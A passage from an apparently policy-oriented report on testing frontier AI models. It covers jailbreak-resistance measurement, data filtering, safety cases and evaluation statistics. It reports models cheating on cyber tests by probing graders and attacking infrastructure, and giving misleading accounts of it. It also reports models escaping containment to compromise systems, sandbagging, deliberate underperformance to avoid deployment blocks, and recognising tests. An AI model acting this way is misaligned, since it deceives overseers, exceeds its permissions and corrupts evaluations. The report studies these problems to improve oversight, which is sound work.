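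After a developer fixes a weakness, the testers attack again. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent example of testing, fixing and retesting, though SecureBio is a private evaluator, not a government institute. It received OpenAI's model on 26 October and tested several versions, including one with the biological filters switched off. That version rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, unlike earlier OpenAI models tested without filters. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

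The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so a tester with access only to the public version would have missed the weakness. The perfect score on the second test is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI knew which kind of request had exposed the weakness. A second test should include requests the developer hasn't seen.

Results also go out of date. SecureBio found that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days, and it now runs BioTIER regularly on models from ten developers. Most scores were flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering about 57%. A model could likewise become more willing to answer hazardous prompts, and testers who checked it only at launch would miss the change.

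### Why testers count hours

Experts have nearly always been able to break safeguards, so testing only whether they can doesn't help to compare models. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. It therefore also measures how long an expert needs to find one.

AISI tested the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, by trying to get help with biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to get past the safeguards on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The expert used a publicly known weakness against the first model but had to develop a new attack for the second. The increase therefore reflects both fixes to known flaws and greater difficulty in finding new ones, and comparing only two models doesn't show how much each contributed.

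Expert time is also a rough measure because it depends on skill and luck. Another expert might have needed three hours or twenty. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When testers use software to search for jailbreaks, they also need to report how much computing power they used and how many attempts they made, since more attempts give the developer more chances to notice.

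AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. This is reasonable for a novice working alone, but copying a published attack may take only minutes. The seven-hour figure is therefore a better guide to how soon someone will find a jailbreak than to how many people will eventually use it. A jailbreak also doesn't make a novice competent. AISI notes that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices completed the core tasks even with the models' safety filters off.

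### Protection depends on the developer's effort

The improvement between the two models came after several developers added new layers of defence, such as better refusal training, filters that monitor conversations in real time, and faster fixes for jailbreaks. AISI found that this progress was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent models, while specialists needed many hours to jailbreak others. Strong protection against biological requests did not always extend to other kinds of harmful request. Protection also varied within a single subject, with some models answering certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

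The differences between subjects have practical causes. A filter built to catch biological requests may do nothing to stop requests about cybercrime, and it's easier to block a subject that has few legitimate uses. An official who hears that a model has strong safeguards should ask which kinds of requests they reliably block.

AISI found that models' ability was only weakly related to how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of ability, with the average success rate of the attacks. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in attack success rates between models.

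AISI thinks the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into it. The R² doesn't prove this, because the calculation didn't include effort, but it does suggest that developers can't rely on a more capable model being safer. If the safeguards stay the same while the model improves, a successful jailbreak becomes more useful to an attacker.

### Open-weight models and filtered training data

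Most of these defences work only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Users of an open-weight model can cheaply remove them, and the developer can't fix downloaded copies when someone finds a new weakness. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps that need attention.

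A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning a dangerous ability by removing the relevant material from its training data. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how well filtering a model's training data works. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. The researchers, some of them from AISI, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

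Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good with other proteins. The effect grew with the size of the model. On the task of predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones between the smallest and largest sizes for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. In the largest model, however, most of the loss on this task came from one family of viruses, the only family for which the researchers were confident of any loss.

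The protection was also cheap to undo. When the researchers trained the filtered models further on the missing proteins, the models regained almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 in computing for the largest model. That model needed at least three times as much computing as the next largest, so the cost might become an obstacle for much bigger models. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing similar filtering in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost less than $100.

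These costs don't include finding the missing data, which is easy for proteins because most protein data is public. In the study, models became good at predicting the proteins of a virus family only when trained on examples from that family. Restricting access to new data on dangerous viruses might therefore work better than filtering data that anyone can download. The researchers tested only one type of model, trained each version once, and measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

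### A short safety case

Test results alone don't show whether a safeguard is good enough for a release. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI published an example for misuse safeguards in May 2025. The example below is much shorter, and its details and figures are invented.

Suppose a model with its safeguards off could help a novice carry out a dangerous biological procedure. The developer wants to release it with the safeguards on, and claims that for six months after release they will prevent novices from getting sustained help with the procedure. Four smaller claims support this one.

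| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a universal jailbreak takes a skilled person days | Six experts worked separately, and the fastest needed 25 hours | A better expert or an automated attack is quicker |
| The developer notices people who are trying | Monitoring flagged all six experts within three hours | Real attackers behave differently from the testers |
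| The developer soon repairs any jailbreak that becomes public | Repairs took five days in two rehearsals | The developer hears about a real jailbreak late, or similar ones survive the repair |
| Nobody gets a copy without safeguards | Outside specialists checked the security of the servers | Someone steals the weights |

The third claim is probably the most likely to fail. The first two concern people who develop their own attacks, but most novices would copy someone else's. Suppose a new jailbreak becomes public every two months, or three times in the six months. If the developer fixes each one in 5 days, a public jailbreak works for 15 of about 180 days, or 8% of the time. If each fix takes 30 days, one works half the time. The 25 hours of expert work is the same in both cases.

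The rehearsals are weak evidence about this because the developer knows from the start that a jailbreak exists. A real one might circulate for weeks before the developer hears of it. A reviewer should also question the word "sustained". A novice who needs weeks of troubleshooting may gain little from a five-day gap, but one who needs a single set of instructions could save it on the first day.

The developer can strengthen the case by committing in advance to a response. For example, it could promise to block all questions on the subject, including harmless ones, if a public jailbreak remains unfixed for more than ten days.

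### What the delay is good for

Safeguards on today's leading models can't keep an ability from malicious people for ever. AISI points out that the cost of developing a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so more developers will be able to build one, and some will protect it badly or release its weights. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay malicious people's access to the ability. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate an ability and when malicious people can make practical use of it.

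For cyberattacks, open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare. An organisation that needs a year to replace an old computer system can't finish in that time unless it starts before the closed model is released. Testing before release can provide an earlier warning, but only if the findings reach the people who run the networks. A private report to the developer may improve the model's safeguards while leaving hospitals and banks as vulnerable as before. In biology, defences such as new medicines take longer to prepare than a software update, so the same delay helps less.

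OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI may give defenders a temporary advantage. It urges governments to get advanced AI to defenders and to require the companies that develop, host and use models to secure their systems. OpenAI sells advanced AI, so it would profit from the first proposal. But it also wants governments to deal with weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, decades-old problems that would need attention even if AI stopped improving.

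### Controls during development

Safeguards against malicious customers don't help before a release, when the developer is already running the model on its own systems. OpenAI disclosed that during internal cyber tests, for which it had reduced its models' safeguards, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. An institute that sees a model only shortly before release would be too late to prevent such an incident.

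On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute set out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent for developers, because risks now arise during development. The practices are voluntary. Three weeks earlier, the Prime Minister had committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also listed controls on training and internal use, and "enforceable containment", among its ten gaps.

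OpenAI's approach, published in *Managing frontier AI risk*, is to contain models in isolated environments during research, test their alignment and monitor them closely during internal use, and protect against both misuse and misalignment after release. In September, OpenAI had argued that structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A safety case written during training would need frequent revision because the model's abilities would still be changing.

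Monitoring is important at every stage, but AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. Testers can attack a monitor much as they attack a safeguard, but they imitate a misbehaving AI agent instead of a malicious customer. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from testing frontier AI companies' internal monitors this way.

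### The objection about unpaid quality control

Developers benefit a lot from this arrangement because government experts find weaknesses in their products, report them privately and check the fixes. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A critic could fairly object that the public is paying for quality control at some of the world's richest companies.

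The public still has good reason to pay for some of this testing. If a safeguard fails badly, most of the harm will fall on people other than the developer, so a developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. An institute also learns things that a company's own quality control can't, such as how much protection varies between companies' models. Finding that out took a tester with access to many companies' models, because each developer mostly sees its own. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings also inform policy decisions.

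The objection is much stronger when only the developer learns the result. AISI didn't name the two models that took 10 minutes and 7 hours to break. Customers therefore couldn't use the comparison to choose the better-defended one, and the developer of the weaker one faced no public pressure. Secrecy makes sense while a weakness is open, but less so once it is fixed. The institute could then name the developer and publish how long the jailbreak took to find and how long the fix took, without describing the attack, though it may be reluctant to do so if it depends on developers' goodwill.

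A government could more easily ask developers to test their own safeguards first and share the results. Its experts would then spend less time finding weaknesses that a competent company should have found itself, such as the publicly known one that let an expert break the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes.

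## Scoring a test and calculating its uncertainty

Officials often receive a test result as a single number, such as a 30% success rate. To judge it, they need to know how the testers defined success and how much the number might change if the testers repeated the test.

### Exact checks

When a question has one right answer, a simple program can grade the model's answer by comparing it with the correct one, such as the hidden flag in a cyber task or the right letter in a multiple-choice question. The program is cheap to run and consistent, but it can fail to recognise a correct answer. In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, Singapore's institute initially scored Llama-3.1 405B at 89.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, well below the British and American scores. The three institutes compared code and logs. The network reported that they had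 extracted the model's final answers differently and set different limits on how much it could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The task itself may also be faulty. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyber task from the network's third exercise that told the agent to use encrypt.txt when the file was actually named encrypt.py. This mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, agents could not download a file they needed, probably because of a fault in the test environment, and both models failed all ten times.

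Exact checks can also pass a model that hasn't done the work, for example one that looked up the answer online or disabled the part of the test it was failing. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly of failed runs and odd results, and to use AI scanners when there are too many to read.

### Human and AI graders

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but the AI Security Institute found that open-ended questions give a much more complete picture of what a model can do. Open-ended answers have to be judged, and human graders are slow and disagree with each other. In the third exercise, graders from several countries judged whether AI agents had handled private data and requests for fraud safely. They disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. When a case was unclear, some graders gave a verdict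 anyway and others declined to.

In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two AI models graded the same work as human graders. The organisers left the AI verdicts off the humans' marking sheets to avoid influencing them. Depending on the language, one model's verdicts differed from the humans' on 15–36% of tasks and the other's on 23–41%, with averages of about 23% and 28%. In most languages the AI graders were too lenient. For example, they sometimes passed agents that had started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. But in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the humans, so testers can't correct for leniency by subtracting the same amount in every language. Newer models may grade better, but testers would need to compare them with human graders to find out.

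NAAIMES recommends doing this check on a representative sample. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses the sample to correct the AI grader's score. In an invented example, an AI grader accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, or 60%. Experts then regrade 100 of the 1,000, chosen at random. The AI grader had accepted 61 of these 100. The experts reject 14 of those 61 and accept two that the AI grader had rejected, so they accept 49 in total. The AI grader's score on the sample was 12 percentage points too high, and subtracting 12 points from the original 60% gives a corrected score of 48%.

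The margin of error on the corrected score is about 8 points either way. Treating the AI grader's 1,000 verdicts as correct would have given a more precise but wrong score of 60%, give or take 3. The experts' 100 verdicts alone would have given 49%, give or take 10, so the AI grader adds only a little precision in this example. It would add more if it agreed with the experts more often. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for such corrections, describes running statistics directly on raw AI grades as common but far too risky.

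### Two or three successes in ten

Even with perfect grading, a small number of attempts leaves a lot of room for chance. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's range The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported, and Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10. The Wilson interval is a good way to calculate a 95% confidence interval from so few attempts:

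(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 2 successes in 10 attempts, the formula gives 28% plus or minus 23 points, or 6% to 51%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −5% to 45%, which includes impossible negative success rates.

| Model and range | Completed runs | 95% interval |
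|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The first two intervals overlap almost completely, so the results give hardly any reason to rank Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5. Two models with the same true rate of 25% would get different scores in about 79% of such comparisons. In a later post, the AI Security Institute reported GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10, which removes the gap.

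A tester would need about 290 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 20% from one of 30%. At $85 a run, the cost AISI gave for Claude Opus 4.6, those runs would cost about $25,000 per model. Testers can tell models apart more cheaply by comparing the average number of steps completed, which AISI also records.

### When nothing happens

Testers often want to show that something is rare, such as an agent attacking a stranger's computer. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce no cases 5% of the time is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

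If a model misbehaves in none of 10 test runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean runs, the upper limit is 3%. To claim with the same confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 clean runs, which would cost $255,000 at $85 each. If one run is bad, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total. Testers therefore usually can't support such a claim for long agent tasks, and an official who sees one made should ask how many runs support it.

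### Why repeats add less than they seem to

The formulas above assume that each attempt is independent evidence. Testers usually run the same tasks several times, and a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of attempts by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results are within a task. If every task is equally hard for the model, ρ is 0. If the model either always solves a task or always fails it, ρ is 1 and the repeats add no information.

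Take 95 tasks, about the size of AISI's cyber suite, and run each ten times. That makes 950 attempts, but they may be worth far fewer:

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts | Margin of error at a 50% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 950 | ±3 points |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 339 | ±5 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 173 | ±7 points |
| 1 | 10 | 95 | ±10 points |

With ρ at 0.5, the first five runs per task are equivalent to 158 independent attempts, and the second five add only 15. No number of repeats would bring the total above 190. Adding new tasks helps more, since the same 950 attempts spread over 190 tasks, with five runs each, would be equivalent to 317 independent attempts.

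Seah and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested two models on 79 cyber tasks, running each task ten times. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The repeats were still useful, because one model both succeeded and failed on 57% of the tasks and the other on 49%. Someone who ran each task once would have recorded many of these as simply solved or unsolved.

The same problem weakens claims about rare behaviour. Suppose a tester gets 3,000 clean runs by using 30 scenarios 100 times each. Even if ρ is only 0.1, those runs provide about as much information as 275 independent runs. They support an upper limit of roughly 1% on the rate of the behaviour, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent runs would support.

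Whether this adjustment is needed depends on what officials want to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on similar questions in general. If officials only want to know how the model does on those 95 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and ten repeats reduce the margin to about 2 points (with ρ at 0.5). But they usually want to know about attacks that nobody has written a task for, and then the margin is 7 points. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on a fixed set of science questions but not in estimated accuracy on similar questions in general. If testers don't specify which kind of accuracy they are reporting, a small lead can look more reliable than it is.

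### HiBayES and stopping early

The design effect is a rough correction that treats all tasks alike. AISI's HiBayES software models the structure of the test directly. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the software as a hierarchical Bayesian framework, which estimates the difficulty of each task, the differences between groups of tasks and the model's overall ability together. Suppose a model fails both its attempts at one task but solves most similar tasks. A simple average would put its success rate on that task at 0%. A hierarchical estimate would be somewhat higher, because two failures are weak evidence, and would move closer to zero after ten failures.

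This sharing of information is most useful when data are scarce, and Luettgau and colleagues intend the method partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The method also lets testers estimate the effects of several settings at once, but it requires more assumptions. If testers group an unusual task with easy ones, the estimate for it will be too high, and with little data their starting assumptions can strongly affect the results. HiBayES also can't make up for missing data. When the network used it in the third exercise, many intervals stayed wide even with ten runs per task.

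NIST recommends a related method, generalised linear mixed models, and gives an example of differences that an average score doesn't show. A group of models scored about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set of logic questions. On the table questions, their results varied less when the same question was repeated, but more from one question to another. A user who could find out which table questions a model got wrong could avoid them, which would be harder with the logic questions.

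Another AISI tool, optstop, saves computing power by ending parts of a test early. According to UK AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it stops sampling when the interval around an estimate is narrow enough or when more data no longer changes the interval. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end. This is safer than letting testers stop when they like the score, because the rule depends on precision and the tool records the reason for every stop.

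In trials on public benchmarks, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. According to *Knowing When to Stop*, the plan was to ask 200 questions ten times each, so the tool used between 60 and 860 of 2,000 runs. That plan was generous, and AISI acknowledges that the tool would save less with a leaner one. With only 60 runs, at least 140 questions would go unasked. This may not matter for an average score, but it matters a great deal if one rare success would be alarming, so the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Testers can first run it in a "shadow mode", in which it reports what it would have saved while the full test continues.

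### The same model in three institutes

The network's joint exercises show that results can depend heavily on factors that confidence intervals don't cover. In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama-3.1 405B the same reading-comprehension test. The British institute measured a score of 73.3%, the Singaporean institute 77.5% and the American institute 82.7%. The British and American margins of error were less than half a point, so chance can't explain the gap of more than nine points between their scores.

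The scores differed mainly because the institutes gave the model different instructions. Britain and Singapore used basic ones, while the United States asked the model to reason step by step and spent time tuning detailed instructions to the test. None of the scores was a mistake. Britain's was closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score was closer to what the model could do. To account for the difference, the institutes reported a range of scores across several setups, which is more informative than any single score.

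Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in February 2025, which tested models in different languages and compared AI graders with human ones. The third exercise was the largest, and one part of it tested two models as agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. The better model behaved safely in 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14–35%. Each model attempted each task only once per language, so every score has a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points, and many of the differences between languages may be chance. The Canadian team suspected that the models sometimes resisted malicious instructions in Farsi only because they were worse at following instructions in that language.

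In the cyber part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models, varying one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the success rate, while changing the instructions or removing a tool had no clear effect. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, worsened Model E's results but not Model F's. The report's closing summary and AISI's web page about the exercise both give this result with the two models swapped.

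In June 2026 Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published a follow-up on how agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them. They noted again that human and automated graders may disagree because they understand a task and its context differently.

### What testers should record

The institutes could only trace Singapore's low mathematics score to its causes because they had kept their code and logs. The network's best-practice document of July 2026 asks evaluators to keep such records for every test:

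- the version of the model and the company that served it, since the same model can perform differently on different providers' systems
- the exact version of the test code
- the settings, instructions and scoring method
- full logs of the model's work, and of the AI grader's if there was one
- the purpose of each run, so that nobody mistakes a trial run for a final result.

It also calls for every result to include a measure of uncertainty and the rule used to combine repeated attempts into one score. The choice of rule can change the result. If a model solves a task in 3 of 10 attempts, its average is 30%. It passes under "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, but fails under a majority rule. Pass@10 is suited to assessing the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly without being caught, and the average to assessing the risk from one who gets a single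 chance.

### NIST's unpublished test data

Good records don't help if the model saw the questions and answers in training. NIST launched a testing platform in July 2026 that avoids this by keeping its data unpublished. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) invites organisations to supply original datasets with a task for models to perform on them, and invites developers to submit models. Participation is voluntary, and NIST runs the tests itself. It plans a public leaderboard that lists each model by name with its scores and their uncertainty.

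The platform started with three tests and results from a single model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos, so they don't measure the dangerous abilities that worry the institutes. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests. Until then, NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

Keeping the data private also prevents outsiders from looking for faults such as the wrong file name in the cyber task. NIST could let a few independent reviewers inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, or publish old questions once it has replaced them.

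## Why a test can understate or overstate the danger

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance on the result. It doesn't help if the model looked up the answers or performed below its ability, or if the test measures something other than the danger officials care about. These errors tend to push every run in the same direction, so a very large test can give a precise but wrong answer.

### Cheating on cyber tests

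A model that gets the right answer by cheating will look more capable than it is. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often this happens in its capture-the-flag tasks. AISI defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target (including the one they were running on) and probed the testing software for the answer.

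All five models tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the differences depend a lot on how each developer trains its models.

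These figures count attempts, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because the AI monitor that searched the records may have missed some. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. That is reassuring about cheating that reviewers can recognise, but a more capable model might cheat in ways they would miss.

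When AISI tried the simpler method of asking the models, they did not consistently admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Reading a model's written reasoning was not reliable either. Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, wrote none in 87% of cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

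When testers find that a model has cheated, the best remedy is to close off the shortcut and rerun the task to see whether the model can do it without cheating. They should also check that the task is solvable. In one AISI test, a faulty setup had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. It did no damage, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

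Small changes to the task can also reduce cheating. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an exercise in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general. It often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt instead. It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, which suggests poor judgement more than a determined effort to cheat.

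### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Cheating in a tenth of runs can add at most ten percentage points to an average success rate, but it can far more severely distort a measure that depends on a few difficult tasks. METR (2026) found this when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

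| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheat as a failure may make the result too low, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to its time horizon estimate. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so a few cheats on long tasks can move the estimate by days.

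METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. An official who had seen only "11 hours" or only "270 hours" could not have known how much the number depended on a scoring rule. Testers should therefore publish the result under each reasonable rule, as METR did, along with the number of cheating runs.

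### Abilities that the tester fails to bring out

Most other errors in a test of ability make the model look weaker than it is. The most common cause is weak elicitation, as AISI's experiments with scaffolds and token limits showed. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate models' maximum abilities.

Testers can look for signs that a test has understated a model's abilities. If the success rate is still climbing when the model reaches its token limit, the limit is too low. If transcripts end with a broken tool or a misread file format, the failure is weak evidence about the model's abilities. After its main runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

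Some models also avoid a request without openly refusing it, for example by giving a vague or partial answer. AISI found such "soft refusals" in the records of its past tests. An automatic grader will mark them as failures, which is another reason to read failed transcripts and to test a helpful-only version.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that people cause, by instructing or training a model to hide an ability, from sandbagging that arises from the model's own learned objectives. The evidence for these two kinds is very different.

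AISI reported in December 2025 that models can deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", when told to, at least some of the time. It had no evidence at that point of a model doing so spontaneously, and its search of past test records for overt signs of sandbagging had found nothing.

That search is weaker evidence than it seems. In AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team trained five models, some to underperform under certain conditions and others as decoys. A second team tried to find the underperformers with ten methods. Reading the models' outputs and questioning them largely failed. Tools that examine a model's internal activity did better, but misleading quirks in the decoys undermined the team's confidence in these tools. AISI's search of its records would probably have missed a model that hid its abilities as well as the underperformers did.

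However, AISI also points out that its trained models had an advantage. A model that underperformed without being trained to would probably have to work out when and how to do so, and might leave traces in its written reasoning. METR looked for such traces in GPT-5, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped to show that strategic underperformance was unlikely. METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. Both checks depend on the developer to provide access to the reasoning and to answer honestly.

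One method in AISI's experiment restored full performance every time. The team gave the model a little extra training on correct solutions from the test, and a single example was enough. This training also improved honest models, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. That may not matter to an official who only needs to know what the model can do. But the method requires permission to train the model and a correct solution to train it on, which may not exist for an open-ended task.

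Evaluators have also borrowed from clinical psychology the idea that a score below chance can suggest deliberate failure. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. A score of 10 would be suspicious, because a person would have to know many of the answers to avoid them so often. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this idea on small language models told to do badly. The models tended to favour options in certain positions rather than avoid the right answers, and the method does not detect that. It would also miss deliberate underperformance that lowered a score from 90 to 60, because 60 is still well above chance.

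### Underperformance without an instruction

A few models have underperformed in experiments without being told to, although the researchers had given them a reason. *Ablations for "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming"* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than it could on questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, apparently to keep its abilities. A critic suggested that the model might simply have thought its developers wanted it to do badly, so the researchers varied the stated consequences of doing well.

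In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI reported on a similar test with o3, a model from 2025. They told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain level would block its deployment. A version from late in its training on ability tasks underperformed in 1.7% of samples, and the released version did so in 10.8%. Under real safety policies, a high score on a dangerous ability can also lead to restrictions. If a model's training data described such policies, it could underperform for the same reason even when the tester doesn't mention them.

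Researchers disagree about the cause. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, argues that worrying behaviour does not establish a bad motive, because the model may be confused about what people want. In a discussion of the related post *Why did my model do that*, one of the researchers who had tested o3 replied that this objection is very common and that they had run many variations to check it. They thought neither obedience nor a wish to please a grader fully explained o3's behaviour, and that o3 seemed to be at least partly avoiding the consequences of a high score. They did not claim that it was trying to preserve itself.

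The dispute matters much more for deciding how to train the model than for interpreting its score. A model that fails a test because it thinks the tester wants it to fail still has the ability. Testers can check for both causes by changing or removing the stated consequences of a high score and seeing whether the results change.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, mainly affects tests of what a model tends to do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test record as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so about 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Within each closed-model family,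 the newest model did best.

Models may distinguish tests from real use partly through a trivial cue, the format. The test records contained many short question-and-answer exchanges, while a larger share of the real ones were coding sessions, so a model could do better than chance by telling these formats apart. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly whether records came from tests, so the results don't show whether the models would consider this unprompted.

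In a test such as AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks a simulated action has no consequences. The result could therefore understate or overstate the danger.

The evidence on how often awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models which say they are being tested behave much as they would otherwise. Other researchers have altered the internal signals linked to awareness and seen models refuse more or fewer requests. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that these signals overlap with those linked to refusal, so the researchers may have changed refusals directly rather than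 through awareness.

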